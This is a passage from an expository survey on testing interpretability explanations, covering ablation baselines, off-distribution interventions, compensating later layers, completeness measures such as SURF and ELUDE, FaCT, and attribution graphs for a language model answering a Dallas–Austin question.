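Activation alone is a much worse guide. For 100 images, Dhamdhere and colleagues compared several measures with the drop in the predicted class's score when they ablated single channels. The correlation was 0.07 for activation, 0.79 for conductance and 0.92 for gradient times activation, though they note that ablating one channel at a time favors gradient times activation. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) applied integrated gradients to the channels of ResNet-50 on 50,000 images. Contributions were concentrated in fewer channels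 than activations were, and a highly active channel could lower the score. A list of the most active labeled units can therefore include some that counted against the decision.

Some tools now automatically combine neuron labels with estimates of each neuron's contribution. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) introduced SemanticLens, which labels neurons with the help of a model such as CLIP and calculates how relevant each neuron was to an individual prediction. Both the labels and the relevance scores need testing.

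### Checking calculated contributions against measured effects

A calculated contribution can predict the effect of an ablation only if both use the same baseline. *FlyHack* (2026) replaced connections in a model of a fly's visual system with mean values and compared the measured effects with gradient-based predictions. The correlation was 0.87 when the predictions used the same mean values and 0.13 when they used a baseline of zero, although the zero-baseline predictions still ranked the most important connections highly.

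Agreement between methods for computing contributions is only weak evidence that they are right. Xie and Al-Moubayed calculated the contributions of SAE features in GPT-2 Small with integrated gradients, gradient times activation, and SHAP, a method based on a feature's average effect across combinations of other features. The three rankings correlated with each other at 0.42 to 0.80. The researchers then increased each feature and measured how far the model's output moved. The rankings correlated with the size of that change at only 0.20 to 0.28, and no method reliably predicted its direction.

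Part of this gap may arise because the researchers computed contributions to a separate classifier, or *probe*, that they had trained on the features, but measured effects on the language model itself. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) supports this explanation. In tests on four language models, gradients predicted whether ablating a feature would raise or lower the output far more reliably than probes did.

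Inactive units can make a method look better than it is. Setting a unit to zero has no effect if it is already zero, so a method can score well just by separating active units from inactive ones. When Xie and Al-Moubayed calculated contributions for individual sentences, the correlation with ablation effects was 0.35 across all the features they considered, but 0.08 across only the active ones. The second figure is the relevant one for a local explanation, which must identify the active units that mattered.

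### Testing a contribution on one input

In the last layer, ablation merely repeats the arithmetic. In earlier layers it is a real test, because the network recalculates everything that comes after the unit. For one photograph, the test has four steps:

1. Run the network and record the lead of the chosen class over the comparison class.
2. Replace the unit's activation with the stated baseline and run the rest of the network again.
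3. Record how much the lead changes.
4. Repeat with random units from the same layer that have about the same activation on this photograph.

If 5 of 200 random units change the lead at least as much as the labeled unit does, a random unit would do as well about 3% of the time. Without this comparison, a checker might attribute damage to the label when switching off almost any highly active unit would cause the same damage. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) notes that the effects of ablation grow with size, and compares labeled sets of neurons with random sets matched for size. The sets for 8 of 16 constructs did more damage than any of 320 random sets at the end of training, up from 2 early in training. This standard is strict because a few random sets happened to contain neurons the model depended on heavily, so a labeled set that fails it may still matter.

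Ablation cannot show whether a bed caused the bed unit to fire. To test that, the checker can edit the bed out of the photograph and, for comparison, edit out something else of about the same size. If the explanation is right, removing the bed should reduce both the unit's activation and the predicted class's lead over a class such as "kitchen" much more than the other edit does.

The edit may also affect other units, so the checker can run the edited photograph again with the bed unit set back to its original activation. If removing the bed lowers the lead over "kitchen" by 2.0, and resetting the unit restores 1.2 of that, about 60% of the effect went through that unit.

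Removing something from the input may be harder to trace than adding it. When Xie and Al-Moubayed added a clause with a clear sentiment to a neutral sentence, contributions scored 0.79 at identifying the features whose activations had changed, where 0.5 is chance. When they deleted the only word that expressed a sentiment, the score was 0.52.

### Claims about a class and claims about one decision

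The best-known unit-removal experiments test claims about whole classes. The 2018 paper *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* measured how much accuracy each class loses when a unit is removed. Bau and colleagues used a similar measure in 2020, setting units to zero without retraining the network. Removing the 20 units most important to "ski resort", out of 512, cut the accuracy for that class from 81.4% to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Accuracy over all 365 classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. Keeping those 20 units and removing the other 492 left the accuracy for "ski resort" at 77.7%.

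This is good evidence that the network recognizes ski resorts with a few units, and other classes gave similar results. But the tree unit probably contributes little when the network classifies a treeless slope, even if that unit is important to the class. Melander and colleagues also studied classes, and found that they could disable a class by removing fewer channels when they chose the channels by their contributions instead of their activations.

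Dhamdhere and colleagues tested single decisions by removing the channels with the highest conductance until the predicted class changed. Across their 100 images, this took an average of 3.7 of the 5,484 channels. Removing the top ten channels according to an older measure changed the prediction for only 5 of the images, so the result wasn't just due to removing several channels at once.

Mu and Andreas also tested single decisions, but by editing images. One unit that supported "swimming hole" responded to water that wasn't blue. When they made the water in a picture blue, the prediction changed to "grotto". Another unit supported "clean room" and responded to ice and igloos. Pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor changed the prediction from "corridor" to "clean room".

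These edits are impressive because their effects could be predicted from the labels, but they don't show that the effects went through the labeled unit. The blue water also changed the predictions of other networks, which don't contain that unit, and Mu and Andreas suggest that the networks had picked up the same bias from their training data. The examples also show only that such edits exist, not how often one would work. Mu and Andreas warn against treating their labels as causal proof.

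Another example from Bau and colleagues shows why a checker should look at the input as well as the unit. They altered a photograph of a ski resort too slightly for a person to see, which made the network classify it as a bedroom. The activations of the snow, mountain, house and tree units fell, and those of the bed, head and sofa units rose in places where there were no such objects. The explanation that the network classified the photograph as a bedroom because it detected a bed might describe the bed unit's contribution correctly, but there was no bed in the photograph.

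### Replacement values that don't mean "absent"

Ablation tests depend on the value that replaces the activation. Zero is the simplest choice, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for the model. Kumar and Ahuja add that a baseline has to remove the whole concept without affecting any others, which zero does not guarantee. The main alternatives remove different things:

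| Replacement value | What the replacement does |
|---|---|
| Zero | Removes the unit's average activation and its variation |
| Average over a set of inputs | Removes only the variation within that set |
| Value from another input | Substitutes that input's information |
| Value from a matched input | Substitutes the value from an input that differs mainly in the concept |
| Constant chosen to minimize the model's error | Removes the variation with as little disruption as a constant allows |

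*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) uses the difference between the first two rows to explain why they measure different kinds of importance. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that averages preserve any information shared by the whole set. If every photograph in the set shows a bedroom, replacing the bed unit's activation with the average leaves most of the evidence for a bed in place. The last row is the method from *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024).

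Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) object in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that replacing a unit's activation with zero, an average or a value from a random input removes a different amount of signal on each input. Suppose the bed unit has an activation of 2.0 on a photograph and 1.0 on a copy with the bed edited out. Setting the unit to zero changes its activation twice as much as removing the bed does. If the activation on the edited copy were 1.8, setting the unit to zero would change it ten times as much, and a unit that barely responds to the bed could look important. The paper proposes using the activation from the matched input, here 1.0 or 1.8 from the edited copy, so that the size of the change reflects the concept.

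### Activations unlike any the model has met

Changing one unit while leaving the others unchanged can produce a combination of activations that no real input would produce. Kumar and Ahuja argue that a network's behavior on such combinations may have little to do with how it normally works.

Taking the replacement from a real input reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple proof in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose two units' activations, measured from their average, always lie within a circle of radius 1. If one real input gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1), copying the first unit's value from the first input into the second gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the center and so outside the circle. The same can happen with almost any shape except a box whose sides are parallel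 to the units' axes.

Such a combination is harmless if later layers ignore what is unusual about it, but harmful if it activates a pathway that normal inputs never use, because the output may then change as expected for the wrong reason. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted such pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so Liu and Chen could tell exactly which interventions depended on them. On a task that required choosing "he" or "she", two common measures of distance from normal activations did worse than chance at identifying interventions that produced the expected output through a planted pathway.

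Liu and Chen propose repeating the intervention while keeping later neurons within the ranges they show on ordinary inputs that lead to the same answer. If the effect disappears, it depended on abnormal activity. The test worked well when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their normal ranges, but it was unreliable when only the combination of their activity levels was abnormal.

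It is less clear how often this happens without planted pathways. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal ranges. In one test on Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did, but that test used an intervention optimized to change the answer without using the directions that normally carry the information. Ordinary ablation of a single unit isn't optimized to find unusual pathways, so its rate is probably closer to the lower figures.

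### Later layers that compensate

Ablation can also make a unit look less important than it was, because later parts of the network compensate for its loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers removed an attention layer from the middle of a language model, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost score. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) raises the question of what a component's "true effect" is if others make up for its loss.

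*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how GPT-2 Small completes a sentence in which Mary and John go to the store and John gives a drink to someone. The model should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads, components that move information between words, help produce the right name. Removing all three changes the right name's lead over the wrong one by only 0.28 out of 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as you would predict from the heads' separate effects.

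One way to find backup components is to ablate each candidate twice, once with the main heads in place and once without them. A backup's effect grows when the main heads are gone. This method distinguished the known backups from other heads with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.67 for the best method that examined only the intact model. However, the checker must already know the main components.

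Ahmad and colleagues argue that the apparent backups are not really waiting for something to fail. They studied four language models that judged statements true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried just over half of the effect on the answer. They then changed those neurons gradually and measured the contributions of later units. Most followed a straight line:

*E*(λ) = *own* + γλ,

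where λ is 1 in the normal model and −1 when the main neurons take their values from the matched statement with the opposite answer. If *own* is 0.5 and γ is −1.5, the later unit contributes −1.0 normally and 2.0 after the swap. It seems to come to the rescue, but it was following the same rule all along and had been opposing the main neurons before anyone touched them. Of 81 later units, 68 responded reliably to the main neurons, and 52 of these opposed them. The rule also fitted seven of the ten attention heads that they could test on GPT-2 Small's task of choosing the right name, and all seven worked against the main heads. Ahmad and colleagues leave open whether it holds for other tasks, especially those in which a model writes longer text.

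Whichever account is right, a checker has to decide whether to include these responses in a unit's measured effect. Suppose a bed unit in an earlier layer adds 3.0 to a score, and a later unit subtracts 1.0 in response. Ablating the bed unit lowers the score by 2.0, which is its total effect. To measure the 3.0 instead, the checker has to ablate the bed unit while holding the later unit at its original activation.

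Kumar and Ahuja reject deletion tests as a measure of faithfulness because of problems with baselines and abnormal activations, and they use a surrogate instead. Their objections are weaker in the last layer, where the score is a simple sum. An unusual combination of activations cannot trigger a hidden calculation there, and no later units can compensate for a deletion. Only the choice of baseline remains a problem.

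## Measuring how much of the decision the explanation leaves out

An explanation can correctly report the contribution of each unit it names and still omit most of what produced the decision. In the bedroom example, the three named units account for only half of the score. Researchers also measure completeness in other ways, and the same explanation can do well on one measure and badly on another.

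### Rival definitions of completeness

The named units' share of the score is easy to calculate in the last layer, but it can hide large contributions that cancel out. Suppose the 4.0 unnamed points come from one unit that adds 10.0 and another that subtracts 6.0. Completeness is still 50%, even though the explanation omits the two largest contributions. If we ignore the signs, the named units account for only 4.0 of 20.0 points, or 20%. The share also changes if we ask why the model chose "bedroom" over "hotel room", since the named units supply 0.35 of the 0.95 points by which "bedroom" leads, or 37%.

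Another measure is recovered accuracy, which *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) introduced along with a method called ConceptSHAP. A small trained network reconstructs a layer's activations from the concepts alone, and the rest of the original model turns the result into a prediction. Completeness is then

(accuracy from the concepts − chance) / (accuracy of the original model − chance).

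If the concepts give 60% accuracy, the original model 80% and guessing 10%, completeness is (60 − 10) / (80 − 10), or 71%. This figure describes a whole set of photographs, so it cannot show what is missing from the explanation of one. It also compares predictions with the correct answers rather than the model's answers. Two classifiers that are each right on 60% of photographs might agree on as few as 20% of them.

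A more direct approach is to check how well the explanation reproduces the model's own output. This requires a *surrogate*, a simple rule that predicts the output from the explanation alone. For the bedroom photograph, a surrogate could add up the named contributions, which gives 4.0 for "bedroom" and 3.65 for "hotel room". If these were the only two classes, the model would give "bedroom" a probability of 72% and the surrogate would give it 59%. The measures then compare as follows:

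| Measure | Result for the bedroom photograph |
|---|---|
| Share of the "bedroom" score | 50% |
| Share of the lead over "hotel room" | 37% |
| Same top class as the model | Yes |
| Probability assigned to the wrong class | 0.13 |

Checking only the top class can miss large errors. Suppose the named units add 3.9 points to a third class, "nursery", and the unnamed units subtract 3.0. The model assigns "nursery" a probability near zero, but the surrogate assigns it 35%. The surrogate still picks "bedroom", so it passes the top-class test even though the explanation omits the units that ruled out "nursery".

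### Early methods that reported the remainder

Some earlier methods included the unexplained part in the explanation itself. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*, divided up a class's weights instead of labeling individual units. These weights form a vector, a list with one number for each unit in the last hidden layer. The researchers trained detectors for 660 objects and parts from the Broden dataset, which gave every concept a vector of its own. They then looked for a few concept vectors that add up to roughly the class's vector:

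*w* = *s*₁*q*₁ + … + *s*ₙ*q*ₙ + *r*.

Here *w* is the class's vector, each *q* is a concept's vector, each *s* is a positive multiplier, and *r* is the *residual*, the part of *w* that the chosen concepts don't explain. The method adds one concept at a time, choosing whichever leaves the smallest residual. Multiplying each term by the unit activations on a photograph gives that term's contribution to the class's score.

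For a photograph that the network classified as "topiary garden", the concept "hedge" contributed 21% of the score, six other concepts together contributed 33%, and the residual, which no named concept accounts for, contributed 46%. For a living room, the residual contributed 40%, and the largest named concept, "wall", contributed 25%. The residual was the largest entry in both cases, but these are single examples, not averages.

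The named shares are also less certain than they look. Concept vectors can overlap, so adding "palm" to the list may change the share for "hedge". Zhou and colleagues allowed only positive multipliers because people find the absence of a concept harder to understand, but this can leave evidence against a class in the residual. They also had paid raters choose which of two explanations for the same prediction seemed more reasonable, but this measures plausibility rather than completeness.

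Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *ELUDE*, allowed negative weights and measured the remainder over a whole set of images. Their surrogate predicts the model's chosen class from the objects and parts that people had marked in each image. They used it on a scene classifier whose 365 classes they had grouped into broader ones:

| Number of classes | Predictions matched from marked contents | Highest match with the network's own features |
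|---|---|---|
| 2 (indoor, outdoor) | 95.7% | 97.7% |
| 16 | 46.2% | 78.0% |

The right-hand column shows how often a linear surrogate could match the model on these images using all of the last hidden layer's activations. Six items, including sky, floor and tree, were almost enough to predict "indoor" or "outdoor". With 16 classes, a surrogate using 29 items matched fewer than half of the model's predictions. Its accuracy also varied widely by class, from 99.0% of the "home/hotel" predictions to none for seven other classes.

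Ramaswamy and colleagues then added a few unlabeled features, each a weighted combination of the network's units. Eight of these raised the match for the 16-class model above 75%, close to the limit. The images that most activated one of them showed castle-like buildings, which suggests that some of these features could be named too. They warn against calling a model interpretable just because few unlabeled features are needed to explain the rest of its decisions, since those features may be very important to them.

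One concept bottleneck model identifies birds from 112 concepts. A surrogate given the true values of those concepts matched only 29.4% of the model's predictions, barely more than the 26.6% for an ordinary network. The match is low at least partly because the bottleneck model uses fractional concept values, while the surrogate received only a yes or no for each concept.

ELUDE's surrogate does not take the labeled units as input, so a good match with the network's decisions does not show that the network used the marked objects. For example, sky predicts the decision "outdoor" whether the network detects the sky itself or something that usually appears with it.

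### Neurons or principal components

An explanation may be incomplete because single neurons are a poor way to divide up a layer. In *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025) compared the neurons of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, with its principal components. A principal component is a weighted combination of all the neurons in a layer. The first component is the combination that varies most across images, and each later one captures as much of the remaining variation as possible.

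In AlexNet's first fully connected layer, 42 principal components accounted for 80% of the variation in activations, while it took the 2,782 most variable neurons to account for the same share. Principal components always do at least as well as neurons in this comparison, because by definition no other set of the same number of directions captures more variation. But the size of the gap shows that the layer's neurons vary together in a small number of patterns. An explanation that names three neurons would describe only a small part of such a pattern.

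To test the effect on the output as well as variation in activations, Dey and colleagues also removed components and neurons, starting with those that varied most. In most layers, removing the top components reduced accuracy more than removing the same number of top neurons. This fits the first result, though removing a top component also removes more of the layer's activity than removing a neuron does.

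Completeness would be of little use if nobody could understand the components. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations* proves that principal components achieve the highest recovered accuracy under strict conditions, but describes their lack of human meaning as a major drawback. Dey and colleagues tested whether people could understand components, using 22 participants. For each component or neuron, participants saw two rows of image patches, one ordered by increasing activation and one shuffled, and had to pick the row that changed smoothly. In every layer, they did better on average with components than with neurons. The test shows that people could see a pattern, but not that they could name it correctly.

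These results are consistent with the 2017 experiment in which rotating a layer reduced the number of units that matched nameable concepts. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) reports a similar drop for AlexNets trained on scenes and on objects. Those rotations produced random mixtures of neurons, while principal components follow the patterns in the data. Neurons can be easier to name than random mixtures and still explain a decision less completely than well-chosen mixtures.

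### SURF, a test of the whole output

Many recent methods explain classifiers with directions that they discover automatically, and each method's developers have tended to evaluate it with a measure of their own. Kumar and Ahuja developed Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF) to compare these methods fairly. Each method provides concepts, in the form of directions, and an *importance* for every concept and class. SURF's surrogate multiplies each concept's activation by its importance and adds up the results:

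predicted score for class *c* = Σ importance(*k*, *c*) × activation(*k*, *c*), summed over the concepts *k* shown for that class.

The bedroom calculation has the same form, with the model's weights as importances.

Kumar and Ahuja chose this rule because a surrogate should do only what a reader could do when connecting the explanation to the prediction. ConceptSHAP's surrogate has about a million trained parameters and needs 205 million arithmetic operations per prediction, compared with about 200 for SURF in the same test. Even if a surrogate that complex predicts the output well, the reader still doesn't know how the listed concepts lead to the decision. Another method, ICE, reconstructs the layer's activations and applies the model's own final layer to them. The ConceptSHAP and ICE surrogates both ignore the importances, so neither can be used to detect that an explanation gives the bed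 too much importance.

SURF reports two errors:

- **Score error** is the average absolute difference between the model's score and the surrogate's score, over all classes and images.
- **Probability error** is half the sum of the absolute differences between their class probabilities, averaged over images. It runs from 0 to 1 and is the amount of probability that the surrogate gives to the wrong classes.

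Score error and probability error can each reveal something the other misses. A large score error may be harmless, because all the scores can shift by the same amount without changing the probabilities. Probability error depends mainly on the most likely classes, so large mistakes in the scores of unlikely classes can barely register.

To test the measures themselves, Kumar and Ahuja built explanations whose relative quality they knew in advance. They used a ResNet-50 classifier trained on 101 kinds of object. The perfect explanation gives each class a single concept, the direction of the class's own weight vector, with the vector's length as its importance. They then replaced the importances with random numbers between 0 and 1, and finally randomized the directions as well. SURF gave these results, averaged over ten runs:

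| Explanation | Same top class | Rank correlation | Score error | Probability error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| Random importances | 97.5% | 0.13 | 2.70 | 0.862 |
| Random importances and directions | 1.3% | 0.00 | 3.17 | 0.883 |

Rank correlation measures how similarly the model and the surrogate rank the classes. With random importances, the surrogate still chose the model's top class 97.5% of the time, though almost everything else about its output was wrong. Each class here has only one concept, and the predicted class's concept is probably so much more active than the others that a random multiplier rarely changes the top class. A developer who checked only the top class would therefore mistake random importances for nearly perfect ones.

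The rival measures failed this check. ICE's measure gave a perfect score to the explanation with random importances. ConceptSHAP's original surrogate matched the model's top class for 9.0% of images with the perfect explanation and 97.6% with the completely random one.

SURF ranks the three explanations correctly, but its probability error is nearly the same for random importances as for complete randomness. This is probably because multiplying the scores by small random numbers brings them closer together, which spreads the probability over many classes. A high probability error can therefore mean that the importances have the wrong overall size, even if their proportions are right.

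SURF does not measure whether an explanation is informative. "The model said 'bedroom' because the activations matched its bedroom direction" would have no error, but a reader would learn nothing from it.

### The benchmark of seven methods

Kumar and Ahuja used SURF to compare seven methods, allowing each to find five concepts per class. The SAE, whose features all classes share, learned the same total number of concepts, 505, with five active at a time. On new images, the results for object classification were:

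| Method | Probability error | Score error | Same top class | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.195 | 1.04 | 99.2% | 0.366 |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 1.97 | 99.7% | 0.149 |
| MCD | 0.426 | 2.60 | 99.4% | 0.145 |
| ICE | 0.628 | 3.33 | 98.9% | 0.093 |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 3.19 | 90.6% | 0.068 |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 3.28 | 6.3% | 0.005 |
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 3.40 | 0.2% | 0.002 |

Even the SAE's surrogate assigned about a fifth of its probability to the wrong classes. ICE matched the model's top class almost as often as the SAE did, but its probability error was more than three times as high. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful to the original model.

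Differences in scale probably account for some of these errors, because several methods calculate importances that were never meant to add up to a score. But they can't account for all of them, because the rank correlations for ICE and CRAFT were below 0.1, and multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking of classes.

Another reason, according to Kumar and Ahuja, is that most of these methods find a class's concepts using only images of that class, so the concepts work poorly on other images. An explanation of why the model chose "bedroom" over "hotel room" has to get both scores right, though this test may seem unfair to someone who only wants to know which parts of a bedroom mattered. SURF also excludes the uninterpretable remainder that helps MCD and HU-MCD reproduce the model's output, because it cannot be shown to a user as part of the explanation.

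The SAE's advantage varied with the model and the task. Its probability error was 0.226 on InceptionV3 but 0.567 on VGG11, where it matched the model's top class for only 62.4% of images. For facial attribute detection, MCD reproduced 96.6% of the model's answers and the SAE 81.9%. For a model that estimates people's ages, the SAE's surrogate differed from the model by 3.67 years on average, which is not small compared with the model's own average error of 5.14 years.

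The benchmark evaluates discovered directions, not labeled neurons. For neurons in the last layer, researchers could use the same surrogate with the model's real weights as importances, so any error would come from the units the explanation omits. Kumar and Ahuja did not run that test, so their results don't show whether a short list of labeled neurons would do better or worse. SURF also applies only to the last layer, where a weighted sum can reproduce the scores.

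### Completeness and brevity

Naming more units could cover what the explanation leaves out, but readers can only use so many. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-Based Explanations* (Ramaswamy et al., 2023) reports that explanations become much less useful to people beyond 32 concepts, while existing methods used hundreds or thousands. The ideal number for a single decision may be even lower, since people can keep only a few items in mind at once.

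Using more concepts doesn't always help. When Kumar and Ahuja increased the number of concepts per class, CDISCO, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and ICE improved only slightly or got worse on at least one of SURF's errors. The SAE improved at first and then fluctuated. Only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily, and their gains soon leveled off. Kumar and Ahuja suggest using the number of concepts at which the curve flattens, rather than an arbitrary number like the 10 for ICE and 25 for CRAFT in earlier work.

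The same approach works for labeled units in the last layer. A developer can sort the units by the size of their contribution and plot the surrogate's error as they add each one to the explanation. The list should end with the combined contribution of the units left out, for example "all other units: 4.0 points". It should also include the largest single contribution among those units, which would reveal a case like the watermark unit.

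### A model with no remainder

A different approach is to change the model so that the explanation leaves nothing out. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) inserts an SAE into an image classifier and passes only the SAE's reconstruction to the later layers, so information that the features miss cannot reach the output. The features' contributions add up exactly to the class score, even when the SAE sits in an early or middle layer.

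The exact sum depends on layers called B-cos layers. An ordinary layer adds constants and sets negative results to zero. In the version described here, a B-cos unit multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, then scales the result by how closely the inputs point in the same direction as those weights. For any one image, the layer is equivalent to a table of weights with no added constants. Multiplying the tables of successive layers gives one weight for each feature and class, and multiplying that weight by the feature's activation gives the feature's contribution to the class. The same calculation traces every feature's activation back to the pixels.

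In one example, a feature for the color yellow contributed 4.3% of the score for "school bus". In another, the model mistook a photograph of basketball for volleyball. Four features, including one for balls and one for jerseys, contributed to both classes, which suggests that the model confused the sports because of what they have in common. Inserting the SAEs lowered accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, by less than 3% in every version tested.

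Even when contributions sum exactly to the output, a feature's contribution may not equal the effect of removing it, because the effective weights depend on the image. For example, a B-cos unit might have weights 0.6 and 0.8 and inputs 3 and 4. The inputs point exactly along the weights, so the output is 1.8 + 3.2 = 5. If the second input becomes zero, the weighted sum falls to 1.8, and the unit multiplies this by the cosine between inputs and weights, now 0.6, to give 1.08. Removing an input that contributed 3.2 therefore lowers the output by 3.92.

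Parchami-Araghi and colleagues therefore also tested the contributions by deleting features, from largest to smallest. Scores and accuracy fell much faster than when earlier measures set the order. In one middle layer, deleting just a few features caused a sharp drop, but those features contributed to every decision, so they explain little about why the model chose one class over another. The contributions still outperformed the other measures when the researchers kept those features in place. Deletion has the weaknesses described earlier, but the result suggests that the contributions identify features the model relies on.

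The model may also be hard to explain briefly. Its SAEs have 8,192 or 16,384 features, of which 8 to 32 can be active at each of a layer's many positions. An explanation that shows only the top six features still leaves something out, although the developer can now state exactly how much.

FaCT does not make the features' names exact. Its training assigns no names, and although 38 volunteers rated its features as much more interpretable than the channels of an ordinary B-cos network, they did not judge whether particular labels fitted. To show that names could be added, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues ran CLIP-Dissect on the six features in the basketball example and picked the best of its top three suggestions for each. The feature they had described as a person with a shirt was named "rugby", and the one for limbs was named "flexible". Even if an explanation using those names reported both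 features' contributions exactly, a user could wrongly conclude that the model had seen rugby in a photograph of basketball.

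## Explaining a language model's answer with labeled neurons and features

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, as a person probably would, or it might have memorized that "Austin" tends to follow such words. So if we say it answered "Austin" because it worked out that Dallas is in Texas, we are making a claim about a step that appears in neither the question nor the answer.

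This claim is harder to check than the one about the bedroom because the relevant units may lie in many layers and at several tokens. In each layer of a language model, attention heads move information between tokens, and a *multilayer perceptron* (MLP) then processes the information at each token with thousands of neurons. An explanation has to identify the units that mattered and show how they affected one another. Researchers call such a set of connected units a *circuit*.

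### How to build an attribution graph

Many neurons in language models are polysemantic, so Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replace them with features that are easier to label. Their method has six steps:

1. **Train a replacement for the MLPs.** A *cross-layer transcoder* resembles an SAE, but it predicts what the MLPs will output instead of copying activations. Each feature reads the model's state at one layer and can add to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. Training penalizes having many features active at once.
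2. **Correct the replacement for one prompt.** At every layer and token, the researchers add an *error term*, the difference between the real MLP output and the predicted one. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others.
3. **Calculate the links.** After these changes, the input to each feature is a plain sum. The link from feature *s* to feature *t* is *a*(*s*) × *w*(*s*, *t*), where *a*(*s*) is the first feature's activation and *w*(*s*, *t*) is the strength of the connection on this prompt.
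4. **Prune.** Removing units and links with little influence on the answer typically leaves a tenth of the units and reduces the behavior explained by about 20%.
5. **Label and group.** Researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it and the words it promotes. They then group features that play similar roles, such as several that respond to Texas.
6. **Perturb the original model.** Researchers change the grouped features' activity in the original model and compare the effects with the graph.

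The diagram of units and links is called an *attribution graph*. Suppose a feature that promotes the word "Austin" receives 1.4 from "Texas" features, 0.9 from features that promote capitals, 0.4 directly from "Dallas" features and 0.3 from error terms. Its total input is 3.0, and the graph accounts for 2.7 of that. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token, so even a short prompt produces a large graph.

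### The path through "Texas"

In the Dallas graph, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a path from "Dallas" to "Texas", and from there to a group they called "say Austin". A second path led from "capital" to "say a capital" and then to "say Austin". They labeled and grouped the features before they perturbed the model, so they couldn't adjust the labels to fit the results:

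| Change to the original model | Effect |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" and "say Austin" weaken, "say a capital" barely changes, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | "say a capital" and "say Austin" weaken, and "Texas" barely changes |
| Suppress "say a capital" | The model gives an answer that isn't a capital |
| Suppress "Texas" and activate "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" |

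The last result is the most convincing. The researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features taken from the same question about Oakland, and the model answered with California's capital. That would be unlikely if the "Texas" features had played no part in the original answer.

Lindsey and colleagues found shortcut reasoning alongside the two steps, so their experiments don't show that the model relied only on the two-step path. The sentence about working out that Dallas is in Texas is therefore at best part of the explanation. The researchers also suppressed features by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal activation, which is a stronger change than switching them off. Swaps with places that aren't US states sometimes needed larger activations to change the answer.

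The example isn't typical either. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from those.

### What the error terms hide

The corrected replacement always gives the same output as the original model on the prompt it was built for. This match is not evidence of accuracy because, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains, the error terms make up for whatever the transcoder fails to capture.

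A harder test is to run the replacement without the corrections. In this test, the best transcoder for an 18-layer test model matched the original model's most likely next token on 50% of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues had excluded prompts that the model got wrong or answered with more than 80% confidence, so the figure leaves out the easiest cases. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* reports 59% for GPT-2 Small. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, but on that study's own prompts. Agreement evidently depends on the model and the prompts, so anyone explaining an answer should measure agreement on prompts similar to the one that produced it.

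Two scores measure how much of a graph comes from error terms. The *completeness score* is the share of the units' inputs that doesn't come from error terms, weighted by each unit's influence on the answer. The *replacement score* is the share of the influence on the answer that can be traced back to the words of the prompt. Suppose every unit gets 80% of its input from features or words and 20% from error terms. The completeness score is then 0.80 however long the paths are, but the replacement score falls from 0.64 (0.8 × 0.8) if every path has two links to 0.41 if every path has four.

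Path length probably explains why a graph's completeness and replacement scores can differ so much. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, a graph built with a cross-layer transcoder had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With a separate transcoder for each layer, which tends to produce longer paths, the scores were 0.78 and 0.37.

A completeness score can also stay high when the transcoder represents the model poorly. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) edited a fact stored in a language model but kept the transcoder trained on the unedited version. On prompts about the edited fact, the median replacement score fell by about 0.3, but the median completeness score fell by only about 0.06, because error terms made up for what the transcoder could no longer represent. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open-source version of the method, achieved a completeness score of 0.95 on GPT-2 and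 Llama-3.2-1B. The *Circuit-Diff* result makes that score harder to interpret, though *CLT-Forge*'s replacement score was also high, at about 0.8.

Sometimes there are too many error terms to trace why a model decided as it did. Ameisen and colleagues scrambled the letters in a request for malware and gave it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which refused. Almost all the units at the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal.

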